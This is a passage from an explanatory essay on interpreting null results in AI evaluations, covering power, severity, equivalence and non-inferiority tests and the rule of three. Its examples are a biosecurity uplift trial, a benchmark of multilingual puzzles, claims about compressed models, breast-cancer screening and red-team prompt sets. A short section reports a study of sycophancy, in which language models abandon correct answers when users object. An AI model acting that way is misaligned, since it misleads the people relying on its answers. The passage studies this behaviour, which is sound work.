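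By the example that Vaccaro and colleagues give, this was not a small trial at all. At the internet group's observed rate, it had over 99% power to detect a fivefold improvement, and its interval excludes one comfortably. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a future trial finding a fivefold uplift would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not have an effect of that size under these conditions. Anyone who thinks a twofold effect would also be dangerous has much less reason to be reassured. (Choosing that limit before the trial, and testing against it directly, is the subject of the next section.)

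The paper's wording is mostly careful but varies. "We observed no significant difference" is correct. Later, Hong and colleagues write that access to the models "did not improve completion", which is stronger than the data justify. The abstract's claim that the models did not "substantially" increase completion is fair only if a doubling is not substantial.

### The other results of the trial

The chatbot group succeeded more often in four of the five individual tasks. In the one later task that most people completed, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% compared with 62.5% (p = 0.025). That comparison leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment. If the chatbots influenced who dropped out, the remaining groups may no longer be alike.

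Because so few people completed the hardest tasks, the team also combined the results of all five in a statistical model. The model assumes that the effects in different tasks are related, so that each task contributes some information about the others, and it allows for some participants being more skilled than others. For a typical task of this kind it estimates that chatbots multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The model puts the probability of any improvement at 85.5%. (The upper limit of 2.62 is the same as in the main analysis only by coincidence.)

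The pooled estimate uses more of the data, but the team decided on it after seeing how few people had finished. It also measures something different from completion, because an attacker who becomes 1.4 times as likely to complete one step may still fail at the next. Hong and colleagues call the average uplift "likely modest". That description fits the estimate of 1.42 but not its upper limit of 2.62, which is higher than the ratio they had planned to detect.

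Researchers can also gain statistical power by measuring how far each person got instead of whether they finished. When the team divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, the chatbot group had a larger share of people reaching the step than the other group did at 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, calls this kind of result a positive trend. It is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. If a few more people in one group make a good start, that group may stay ahead at every later step. A model of how far people progressed in each task accounts for this and gives probabilities between 81% and 96% that chatbots helped.

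Given these results, the chatbots are more likely to have given some help than the nine completions alone would suggest. The results don't show that the chatbots helped enough for more people to finish.

### Later readings, and models from 2026

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) uses the participants' conversations and notebooks to dispute some readers' view that the result shows laboratory work depends on practical skill that text cannot convey. One task began with a choice of materials, which people could make entirely at a computer. According to the original coding, 56 people in the chatbot group made the right choice and only 12 of them completed the task, which suggests that practical skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, only 29 people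 used the right materials and method in their last attempt. If 12 of these 29 succeeded, the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 41%.

Many of the failures were therefore mistakes in planning, and the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. This seems plausible, but better advice on one step might not lead more participants to finish, and only a trial could show whether it does. Their analysis leaves the 2025 trial's statistics unchanged but weakens the case for applying them to newer models.

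According to the post for METR, the trial may also have underestimated how much the models could help people, because many participants may have been slow to learn how to use them. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models diagnose problems. However, Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not detectably more successful in the task they examined.

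The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* advises caution with negative results from studies like this, because a larger sample might reveal capabilities hidden by statistical noise. The Forum, an industry association that helped pay for the trial, also says that such studies can establish that risk is low by showing that a model does not appear to enable a threat. A study can do this only if it is large enough to detect the effects that would matter.

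No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on the Active Site trial for evidence about practical work by novices. It also cites a study of biology tasks on a computer, in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) does use 2026 models, but it describes a programming pilot that compares two models. People using the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older one achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether novices in a laboratory do better with a model than without one.

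### Correcting for many comparisons

An earlier dispute about biological uplift concerned another factor that affects statistical power. In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues. The researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants did no laboratory work but answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and their answers were scored out of ten. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among biologists with GPT-4 than among those without it, and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was higher by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and OpenAI concluded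 that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

Researchers correct for multiple tests because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. A researcher who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if there is no effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each p-value must be below 0.5% to count as significant, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%.

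Correcting for multiple tests lowers each test's power. In the photograph test with 50 trials, correcting for ten tests would raise the passing score from 32 correct answers to 35, and the 70% system's chance of passing would fall from 86% to 57%. The researcher would need about 85 trials to restore the original power.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected that the correction had made a worrying result look harmless. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested. Corrections of this kind reduce the risk of reporting an effect that isn't real, which is the main concern when a company says that its product works. But they also increase the risk of missing a real effect, which is the main concern when a company says that its product is not dangerous.

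Marcus was right that the correction made a real effect harder to detect, but dropping it would not have settled the matter. OpenAI measured several outcomes in two groups of people, and picking out the most alarming one afterwards makes a false positive more likely. A false positive can also do harm, for example by leading a developer to block ordinary biology questions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest lenient corrections for this kind of study, and want researchers to publish both the corrected and uncorrected p-values, along with effect sizes and intervals.

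Active Site largely avoided this problem by naming a single primary outcome in advance, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Its team did not correct the tests of the four later tasks, reasoning that each measured a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required p-values below 1.25%, so the result for regular attenders, at 2.5%, would not have been significant.

The larger weakness of the OpenAI study was its size. With about 25 people in each group compared, an uncorrected test has 80% power only for effects of about 0.8 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large. The 95% interval for a difference would extend nearly 0.6 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. A lack of significance, with or without a correction, cannot support the claim of "at most a mild uplift", because that claim is about the upper end of the interval.

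### Power calculated after the fact

A researcher with a null result may try to show that the test was sensitive enough by calculating its observed power, which is its power to detect a true effect as large as the one observed. In the photograph test, for a system that got 12 out of 20 right, or 60%, the observed power is 13%.

In *The Abuse of Power* (2001), John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey criticised using the observed effect to calculate a test's power after a null result. For a given test and sample size, the observed effect determines both the p-value and this "observed power", so either can be calculated from the other. In many common tests, a p-value exactly at the significance level gives an observed power of about 50%, and every null result gives less. Reporting that a non-significant result had low observed power therefore only repeats that it was not significant.

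Using observed power to judge how strongly a null result supports the absence of a capability is redundant, and it also ranks results in the wrong order. A system that gets 14 out of 20 right just misses significance and has an observed power of 42%, while one that gets 10 right has an observed power of 2%. If higher observed power made a null result better evidence of absence, there would be stronger evidence against the system with 14 correct answers than against the one with 10.

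The 36% and 73% figures for the Active Site trial are not observed power in this sense, because Hong and colleagues took the internet group's completion rate from the data but chose the odds ratios of 2 and 3 themselves. If they had used the observed effect, in which the chatbot group did slightly worse, they would have calculated a power of around 2%, which would have been uninformative.

### Severity

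Another limitation of power, even when researchers calculate it properly, is that it doesn't reflect how far a failing score falls below the bar. A system that gets 14 out of 20 right and one that gets 8 right both fail a test with 42% power to detect a true rate of 70%, but the score of 8 is stronger evidence against that rate.

*Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (2006), by Deborah Mayo and Aris Spanos, proposes a measure that uses the actual score. For a null result, the claim to be tested is that the true effect is no larger than some amount. The severity with which the claim has passed the test is the probability of a better score than the one observed if the true effect were exactly that amount. When severity is high, a larger effect would almost certainly have produced a better score, so the claim has good support. The measure develops Neyman's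 question about the *Gammarus* families, which was how often such an unremarkable result would occur if there were an important difference.

| Correct answers out of 20 | p-value | Observed power | Severity for "right at most 60% of the time" | Severity for "right at most 70% of the time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.8% | 42% | 13% | 42% |
| 12 | 25% | 13% | 42% | 77% |
| 10 | 59% | 2% | 76% | 95% |
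| 8 | 87% | 0.2% | 94% | 99% |

As scores get worse, observed power falls but severity rises. For a score of 14, the severity for "at most 70%" equals the test's power to detect a rate of 70%, because both are the probability of scoring 15 or more at that rate. Power is therefore the severity of the least convincing null result. This makes it useful for planning, before the score is known, but afterwards it can understate how much the test has ruled out.

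The table also shows why a null result rarely supports a single conclusion. A score of 10 is good evidence that the system is right at most 70% of the time, and weaker evidence that it is right at most 60% of the time. The probability that either claim is true also depends on how plausible it was before the test, so severity does not measure that probability. In simple cases like this one, severity gives the same information as a set of confidence intervals, since the upper end of a 95% interval is the value at which severity reaches about 97.5%. Its advantage is that researchers must name the effect they claim to have ruled out.

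If chatbots had doubled the completion rate, the Active Site trial would probably not have produced a significant result, but it would have had a roughly 90% chance of producing a better result for chatbots than the observed four completions against five. The claim that chatbots at most doubled the rate therefore has a severity of roughly 90%. The severity is about 80% for the claim that they increased it by at most half, and not much above 50% for the claim that they did not increase it at all. These figures are approximate because there were only nine completions, and they leave out the other tasks, where the chatbot group mostly did better.

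## Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Researchers can use an equivalence test to check directly whether an effect is too small to matter. Before the trial, they choose the largest effect they would consider unimportant and set the risk of wrongly calling an effect unimportant. They then check whether the data rule out any effect larger than the one they chose. The severity figures for the Active Site trial are similar, but they use an effect size chosen after the trial.

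Drug regulators and psychologists use equivalence tests fairly often, but many other scientists don't. About half of research papers and conference presentations treat a non-significant result as showing that there is no effect, according to the University of Oxford, whose researchers co-wrote a paper on the subject in the journal *PNAS*. The researchers recommend equivalence tests instead, and warn that small or noisy studies will usually be inconclusive.

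### Two tests against a margin

Suppose a developer replaces a model with a cheaper version and declares in advance that a change of less than two percentage points in accuracy would not matter. Two points is the margin, m. In an ordinary test, the null hypothesis is that the two versions are equally accurate. In an equivalence test, it is that they differ by at least the margin. The usual procedure, called TOST (two one-sided tests), splits this into two statements:

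1. The new version is worse by two points or more (the difference is at or below −m).
2. The new version is better by two points or more (the difference is at or above +m).

The developer may conclude that the versions are equivalent only if the data reject both statements, each at the 5% level.

Suppose the cheaper version scores 0.6 points lower, with a standard error of one point (the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference). The difference is 1.4 standard errors above −2 and 2.6 below +2, so the p-values are 8% and 0.5%. The developer can rule out an improvement of two points but not a loss of two points, so it has not shown equivalence. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error. The same difference would then be 2.8 standard errors above −2, with a p-value of 0.3%, and both tests would succeed.

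Checking a confidence interval is a quicker way to reach the same result. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, running from −2.2 to +1.0 in the smaller test and from −1.4 to +0.2 in the larger one. Both one-sided tests succeed exactly when the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. The true difference cannot be both below −2 and above +2, so at most one of the hypotheses being tested is true, and the developer has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

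An equivalence test does not replace the ordinary test for a difference, and researchers can run both on the same data. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Equivalence shown | Equivalence not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference detected** | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter | There is a difference, and it may be large enough to matter |
| **No difference detected** | Any difference is too small to matter | Unresolved |

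A null result in the ordinary test could belong in either cell of the bottom row, so "no significant difference" can describe either a fairly strong finding or no finding.

A researcher who hopes to find no difference benefits from a small sample in an ordinary test but needs a large one in an equivalence test, because a small sample gives an interval too wide to fit inside the margin.

### Logic puzzles in English and Korean

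*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, has examples of all four outcomes. The researchers gave 15 language models logic puzzles in English and Korean. Eight of the puzzle types, including Sudoku, were direct translations. The same program generated these puzzles in both languages, and only the wording differed. Each model attempted 2,400 of them in each language. The researchers had declared a margin of ten percentage points. Among the 12 models with an overall accuracy above 3%, English accuracy minus Korean accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points, and the researchers concluded that the models performed equivalently in both languages.

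Two other puzzle types, ciphers and arithmetic with letters in place of digits, used Roman letters in English and the components of Korean syllables in Korean. The claim of equivalence did not cover these puzzles because the tasks differed between the two languages, but applying the ten-point margin to them gives the outcomes that the translated puzzles did not. The intervals below are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming that the puzzles are independent samples.

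| Model and puzzles | English minus Korean | 90% interval | Difference detected? | Within ten points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, translated puzzles | −1.2 | −3.4 to +1.0 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, translated puzzles | +5.0 | +2.6 to +7.4 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ciphers | +68.7 | +64.0 to +73.4 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.5-397B, letter arithmetic | −5.3 | −11.8 to +1.2 | No | Not shown |

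Qwen3.5-397B produced a null result on both kinds of puzzle, but only the result for translated puzzles supports equivalence. The models attempted 300 letter-arithmetic puzzles in each language, too few to exclude a ten-point gap. By the same calculation, Qwen3.5-27B and Solar-100B show a detectable difference between the languages on translated puzzles, but it is well within the margin for both models.

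Those differences may still matter, because ten points is a generous margin. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 49.5% of the translated puzzles in English and 44.5% in Korean. That is about a tenth fewer, which a Korean user might well care about. Solar-100B solved only 14.7% in English, so it could have solved nearly two-thirds fewer in Korean and still been within ten points.

The researchers had a good reason to leave out the weakest models, since two scores near zero can't differ by much. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.3% in English and 1.2% in Korean. That difference is easily within the margin, but only because the model could solve hardly any of the puzzles in either language.

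### Three results from a sycophancy benchmark

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) never reported an effect as absent merely because the p-value was above 5%. They also required either an equivalence test against a limit fixed in advance or a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another.

Gupta and colleagues studied SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. SycEval's objections include an instruction to answer concisely, which makes the replies easier to grade. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction to the original question to test whether its position affected the results. Llama-3.1-8B then gave in 5.1 percentage points less often. Qwen3-4B gave in 0.7 points more often, and the equivalence test confirmed that any effect on this model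 was negligible.

Gupta and colleagues also compared objections made before the model's answer with objections made after it. Qwen3-4B sided with the user 5.7 points more often when the objection came first, a difference they describe only as not significant. This does not establish that the order has no effect, since the estimate is larger than the 5.1 points they detected for Llama-3.1-8B. The result is best treated as unresolved.

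The confirmed null comes from a free-form version of the test, in which Qwen3-4B gave in 35.6% of the time without the changes, so the rate had plenty of room to rise or fall. In a multiple-choice version, the same model gave in only 4.7% of the time. An instruction that reduced sycophancy could have lowered that rate by at most 4.7 points, so a finding of equivalence there would have been much weaker evidence.

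### Claims that a compressed model matches the original

Developers often compress a language model by storing its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits each. This reduces the memory the model needs, and developers usually claim that the loss of quality is "negligible" or that the model is "near-lossless". These are claims of equivalence. In the August preprint *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 17 such claims from research papers, developers' model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. One did not meet the audit's criteria, which left 16.

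None of the 16 papers declared a margin. Ten made the claim only in words. The other six gave numbers, but these were all measured results, such as the percentage of the original model's accuracy that the compressed model retained. None released the models' answers to individual questions for the tasks the claim was about, so outside readers could not run an equivalence test. Five gave too little information for any assessment, in some cases because the main evidence was a chart without numerical values.

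Singh applied a two-point margin to the remaining 11 evaluations, calculated how many questions each would have needed, and found that ten had enough. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method, which used 1,838 questions when it needed 2,010. This shortfall depends on an estimate that the paper didn't supply. Most of these developers could therefore probably have supported their claims if they had declared a two-point margin and run the test. Singh does not call any of the claims false.

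The audit also shows why the answers to individual questions matter. When some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, the changes partly cancel in the average. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but in the median comparison, exactly one of the two models was right on 12% of the questions. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a geography test of 198 questions, compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right.

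Singh's counts also imply how the 1,707 comparisons divide among the four outcomes at a two-point margin:

| | Equivalence shown | Equivalence not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference detected** | 11 | 379 |
| **No difference detected** | 110 | 1,207 |

Only 110 of the 1,317 null results (8%) were evidence that the models were equivalent. This is partly to be expected, because many of the comparisons used small sets of questions on a single school or university subject. The collection is also not a random sample of compressed models, since it includes only those that people chose to publish results for. But for the other 1,207 results, a reader who took "no significant difference" to mean "no important difference" would have lacked the evidence for it.

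Gains and losses cancel even more closely between two compressed versions of the same model, which is the choice many users face. Singh compared GPTQ with another method, AWQ. Both adjust the compression to a sample of text, so Singh used the same five samples to make five versions with each method. On 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the GPTQ versions of a model called Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.28% and the AWQ versions 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. Yet on average, only the GPTQ version solved 9.12% of the problems and only the AWQ version solved another 8.54%, so the two differed on 17.66%.

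Singh calculates that showing equivalence within two points would take 2,730 problems at this rate of disagreement. With 1,000 problems, the 90% interval for a single pair of versions extends about 2.2 points on either side of the measured difference, so it could not fit inside a two-point margin even if both versions scored the same.

Showing that the two methods are equivalent in general would require testing additional compressed versions, not just more problems. GPTQ scored 0.2 to 2.2 points higher than AWQ with four of the five text samples and 2.3 points lower with the other. That variation comes from the compression, so more problems would not average it out.

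Many readers will also read too much into equivalence in accuracy. The geography test shows that a model can keep its score while a third of its answers change from right to wrong or the reverse. A developer who wants to claim that a compressed model behaves like the original should also declare a margin for the share of changed answers.

### How many questions an equivalence test needs

Singh's sample sizes come from a short formula. Both models answer the same n questions. Each question is scored −1 if only the original model gets it right, +1 if only the compressed model does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the measured difference in accuracy. If the true difference is zero, the variance of a single score is the disagreement rate d, the proportion of questions on which exactly one model is right, so the standard error of the measured difference is √(d/n).

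The 90% interval lies inside the margin if the measured difference is less than m − 1.645 × √(d/n) away from zero. Suppose the true difference is zero and the developer wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of showing equivalence. The test may then fail 20% of the time, and because the measured difference is as likely to be too high as too low, each kind of failure may happen 10% of the time. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by more than 1.282 standard deviations 10% of the time. The margin must therefore be at least 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors wide, which gives:

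n = d × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

For MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, the typical disagreement rate in Singh's collection is 0.14. With a margin of 0.02, n is 0.14 × 8.56 / 0.0004, or about 3,000 questions.

Singh's own figure is 2,164, because the preprint uses 0.842 in place of 1.282. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by more than 0.842 standard deviations 20% of the time. With 2,164 questions, the measured difference would be too low 20% of the time and too high another 20%, so the test would have only 60% power. Singh's appendix explains why 1.645 is the right value for the significance level, but does not divide the failures between the two ends. *Sample Size and Power*, a Penn State course page, takes the same shortcut. *Some theory on equivalence trials*, an appendix to an online statistics text, derives the formula with the failures divided,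 and *Sample Size Calculator*, from the Indian veterinary epidemiology institute NIVEDI, also divides them.

The correction raises Singh's requirements by 39%, for example from 2,730 problems to about 3,780 for the comparison of GPTQ and AWQ. It makes little difference to the audit. The GPTQ paper falls further short, but the other ten evaluations had more than enough questions, since they could have detected differences of half the margin or less. But the correction does overturn Singh's remark that detecting a difference takes more questions than showing equivalence at the same margin.

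| Aim, on MMLU with 80% power | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Show equivalence within 2 points, if there is no true difference | about 3,000 |
| Show equivalence within 1 point, if there is no true difference | about 12,000 |
| Show equivalence within 2 points, if the compressed model is truly 1 point worse | about 8,700 |
| Detect a true difference of 2 points | about 2,750 |
| Show that the compressed model is less than 2 points worse, if there is no true difference | about 2,200 |

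Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. A small true difference also increases the number, because the test then has to distinguish one point from two instead of zero from two. Harder questions do not necessarily require a larger test. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, needs only about a third as many questions as MMLU, because compression changed fewer of the results on GPQA. On MMLU, testing the two models on separate sets of questions would take 3.6 times as many questions as testing both on the same set.

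Singh's figure of 2,164 is correct for the case in the last row of the table. Showing only that the compressed model is not much worse requires ruling out a large loss but not an improvement, so the measured difference can fail the test in only one direction. This is the more natural claim for most people choosing between a large model and a smaller copy.

### Not much worse

A non-inferiority test is the half of an equivalence test that rules out a loss as large as the margin. Its null hypothesis is that the new system is worse by at least the margin. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that the new system is better, equal, or worse by less than the margin.

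The largest such test of a medical AI system is probably the Swedish MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists without it. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in the *Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026).

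That result was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one, after screening has failed to detect them. The protocol set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the AI arrangement would fail unless the data excluded a rate 20% higher than normal. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the trial showed non-inferiority. (Using the 95% interval instead of the 90% one is stricter, and limits the risk of a false conclusion to 2.5%.)

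The ordinary test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.41, a null result. The margin let the researchers say that AI-supported screening raises the rate of interval cancers by at most 18%, or about 0.3 per 1,000 women, rather than only that they had not found a difference.

The result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the 12% reduction non-significant.

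The trial also passed only narrowly. If the two groups had had the same rate of interval cancers, the confidence interval would have run from roughly 0.74 to 1.35, and the trial could not have excluded a 20% increase even with more than 100,000 women. The researchers could show that the AI group was not much worse only because it did somewhat better than the other group. The Active Site trial had the same problem with rare events on a smaller scale.

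A null result that narrowly misses significance can still support a one-sided claim. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, MASAI's earlier interim analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without (p = 0.052). The researchers reported this as evidence that detection had not declined, which was reasonable because the 95% interval for the ratio ran from 1.0 to 1.5 and almost ruled out a decline. It would have been wrong to report that AI made no difference to detection.

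For claims about dangerous capabilities, the test only has to rule out a large improvement. A developer who claims that a model gives novices no important help with laboratory work does not have to rule out that it made them worse, because that would not be alarming. The p-value in such a test is one minus the severity. In the Active Site trial, the claim that chatbots at most doubled the completion rate had a severity of roughly 90%, so the p-value was roughly 10%. If the team had declared a doubling as its margin, the trial would have failed to rule out a larger improvement at the 5% level.

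### When the new system may be better

Using a two-sided test for a one-sided question can lead to absurd decisions. One example comes from using language models to label data, such as judging which of two answers is more helpful. There is often no independent way to establish the correct label, so researchers look at how well human annotators agree with one another. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a model can replace one of these annotators.

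For each item, the test draws the labels of several people, usually three, and replaces one person's label with the model's. It calculates agreement for the all-human and mixed panels, and repeats this many times with different samples of items and labels. The model passes if the data show that replacing a person with the model lowers agreement by no more than a given margin.

Suppose agreement among people is 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the margin is 0.04. When the model replaces one person, agreement rises to 0.70, and the 90% interval for the change runs from +0.06 to +0.14. The model easily passes a non-inferiority test, but it fails an equivalence test because it agrees with people better than they agree with each other, which puts the whole interval above +0.04.

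Omar and colleagues make this objection to an earlier procedure, the Statistical Turing Test, which checks whether human panels and mixed panels are equivalent. A two-sided test would be suitable for imitating human annotators, including their disagreements. If the aim is to get good labels cheaply, there is no reason to reject a model for being more reliable than people. In simulations with known correct labels, their own test accepted more of the models that were better than the human annotators than the Statistical Turing Test did, at any given rate of accepting worse ones. With real data, higher agreement is less conclusive, since a model that repeats people's most common mistake would also increase it.

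Models often fail this test. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the standard prompting method. When each model used whichever of five methods suited it best, the number rose to 95. Some of that increase may be luck, because five attempts give an unsuitable model more chances to pass.

A two-sided test is the right choice when a change in either direction would be a problem. If a developer wants to apply a model's safety test results to a compressed copy, a copy that is better at writing malicious code is as much of a problem as one that is worse at refusing to write it.

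### Choosing the margin

One objection to all of these tests is that the margin is arbitrary. Singh could have chosen one point instead of two, and Choi and colleagues five instead of ten. A researcher who wants to show equivalence can always choose a margin that is wide enough.

Ideally, the margin comes from the decision that depends on the test. A hospital might ask how many more missed cancers it would accept in exchange for less work for its radiologists. In MASAI, a 20% increase would have meant about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is acceptable, but they would be disagreeing about an outcome that matters to them. Vaccaro and colleagues apply the same idea to dangerous capabilities when they advise choosing the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern.

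Researchers can also compare the difference with variation that people already tolerate. The Statistical Turing Test takes its margin from the gap in agreement between two groups of human annotators. The test by Omar and colleagues allows disagreement to increase by at most 10% when a model replaces one of three annotators, so the margin is wider for subjective tasks, where people disagree more. In the example above, people's disagreement was 0.40, which gives the margin of 0.04. Omar and colleagues chose 10% using simulations of how often better and worse models would pass. Such a margin is easier to defend than a round number, but it depends on the existing variation being harmless, and a careless model may pass if the human annotators disagree because they are careless.

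Many margins are conventions. Singh's two-point margin has no justification beyond allowing 11 claims to be assessed by the same standard. A convention also doesn't limit how often a margin can be used, so small losses can add up. If a developer compares each new version of a model only with the previous one, five successive losses of 1.5 points would each fall within a two-point margin, but the model would end up 7.5 points worse. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the accumulated loss.

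Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the results, whatever its source. Singh learned this during the audit, after treating the largest difference that each source had reported as that source's own margin for a time. By this standard, five evaluations appeared to be too small instead of one. Singh later withdrew these results because measuring a difference is not the same as declaring it tolerable. The opposite mistake is to choose a margin just wide enough to include the observed difference, which would make almost any claim of equivalence succeed.

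Researchers can also let readers choose the margin by reporting the smallest one that the data support. For an equivalence test, this is whichever end of the 90% interval is further from zero. For a one-sided test, it is the end in the direction that would do harm.

| Comparison | Tightest margin supported | Risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, translated puzzles in English and Korean | 3.4 points | 5% |
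| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same puzzles | 7.4 points | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, letter arithmetic | 11.8 points | 5% |
| Interval cancers with AI-supported screening | 18% more | 2.5% |
| Novices completing the core laboratory tasks with chatbots | 2.6 times as many | 2.5% |

Readers can apply their own margin instead of the ten-point one. A reader who considers a five-point gap between languages important can see that the data exclude it for Qwen3.5-397B on translated puzzles but not for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The error rate holds even though the reported figure depends on the data, because the true difference will exceed that figure in at most 5% of such tests (2.5% for the last two rows).

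This answers the objection for readers, but not for an organisation that has to act on the result. A company that sees "at most 2.6 times as many" still has to decide whether to release the model. If it has not said beforehand how much uplift would be too much, it can easily persuade itself that 2.6 is acceptable.

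## Zero successes in many attempts

Rare outcomes made the Active Site and MASAI results hard to interpret, and many tests of AI systems produce no successes at all. If a model fails 100 times out of 100, its measured success rate is 0%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average still has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

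### The highest rate that a clean run leaves open

Suppose a system has the same probability p of success on each of n independent trials. It fails any one trial with probability 1 − p, and all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. A run without a single success, or clean run, therefore becomes less likely as p rises. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which its probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

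For ten trials, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the bound is 1 − 0.741, or about 26%. When the number of trials, n, is larger, the bound is about 3/n, because n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were claiming that endoscopic operations had no mortality because no patient in their own series had died.

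| Trials, all without success | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 68 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% |
| 2,100 | 0.143% | 0.143% |

The shortcut gives a slightly high result for small tests. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne suggests 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which gives 25.6% for ten trials. All these figures put the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. A researcher who allows only 2.5% there, as in an ordinary two-sided interval, gets about 3.7/n.

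A system with a true success rate above the bound would have produced zero successes less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) provides a case in which the true rates were known. To study how language models explain a tool's failures, Mao programmed the tool to fail at eight rates between 20% and 0.01%. At the three lowest rates, the tool never failed across 90 combinations of model and conditions. Mao correctly attributed this to too few trials, and added a second experiment in which a failure was certain to happen.

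### How many clean trials a claim needs

The same equation shows that excluding a rate p takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) trials without a success. Excluding a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Engineers use the equation to plan reliability tests, as Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares these requirements with eight sets of test questions that developers use to support safety claims. One set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, and the largest has 2,100.

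| True rate of harmful answers | Clean trials needed to exclude it | Chance of a clean run with 520 prompts | Chance with 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 95% | 81% |
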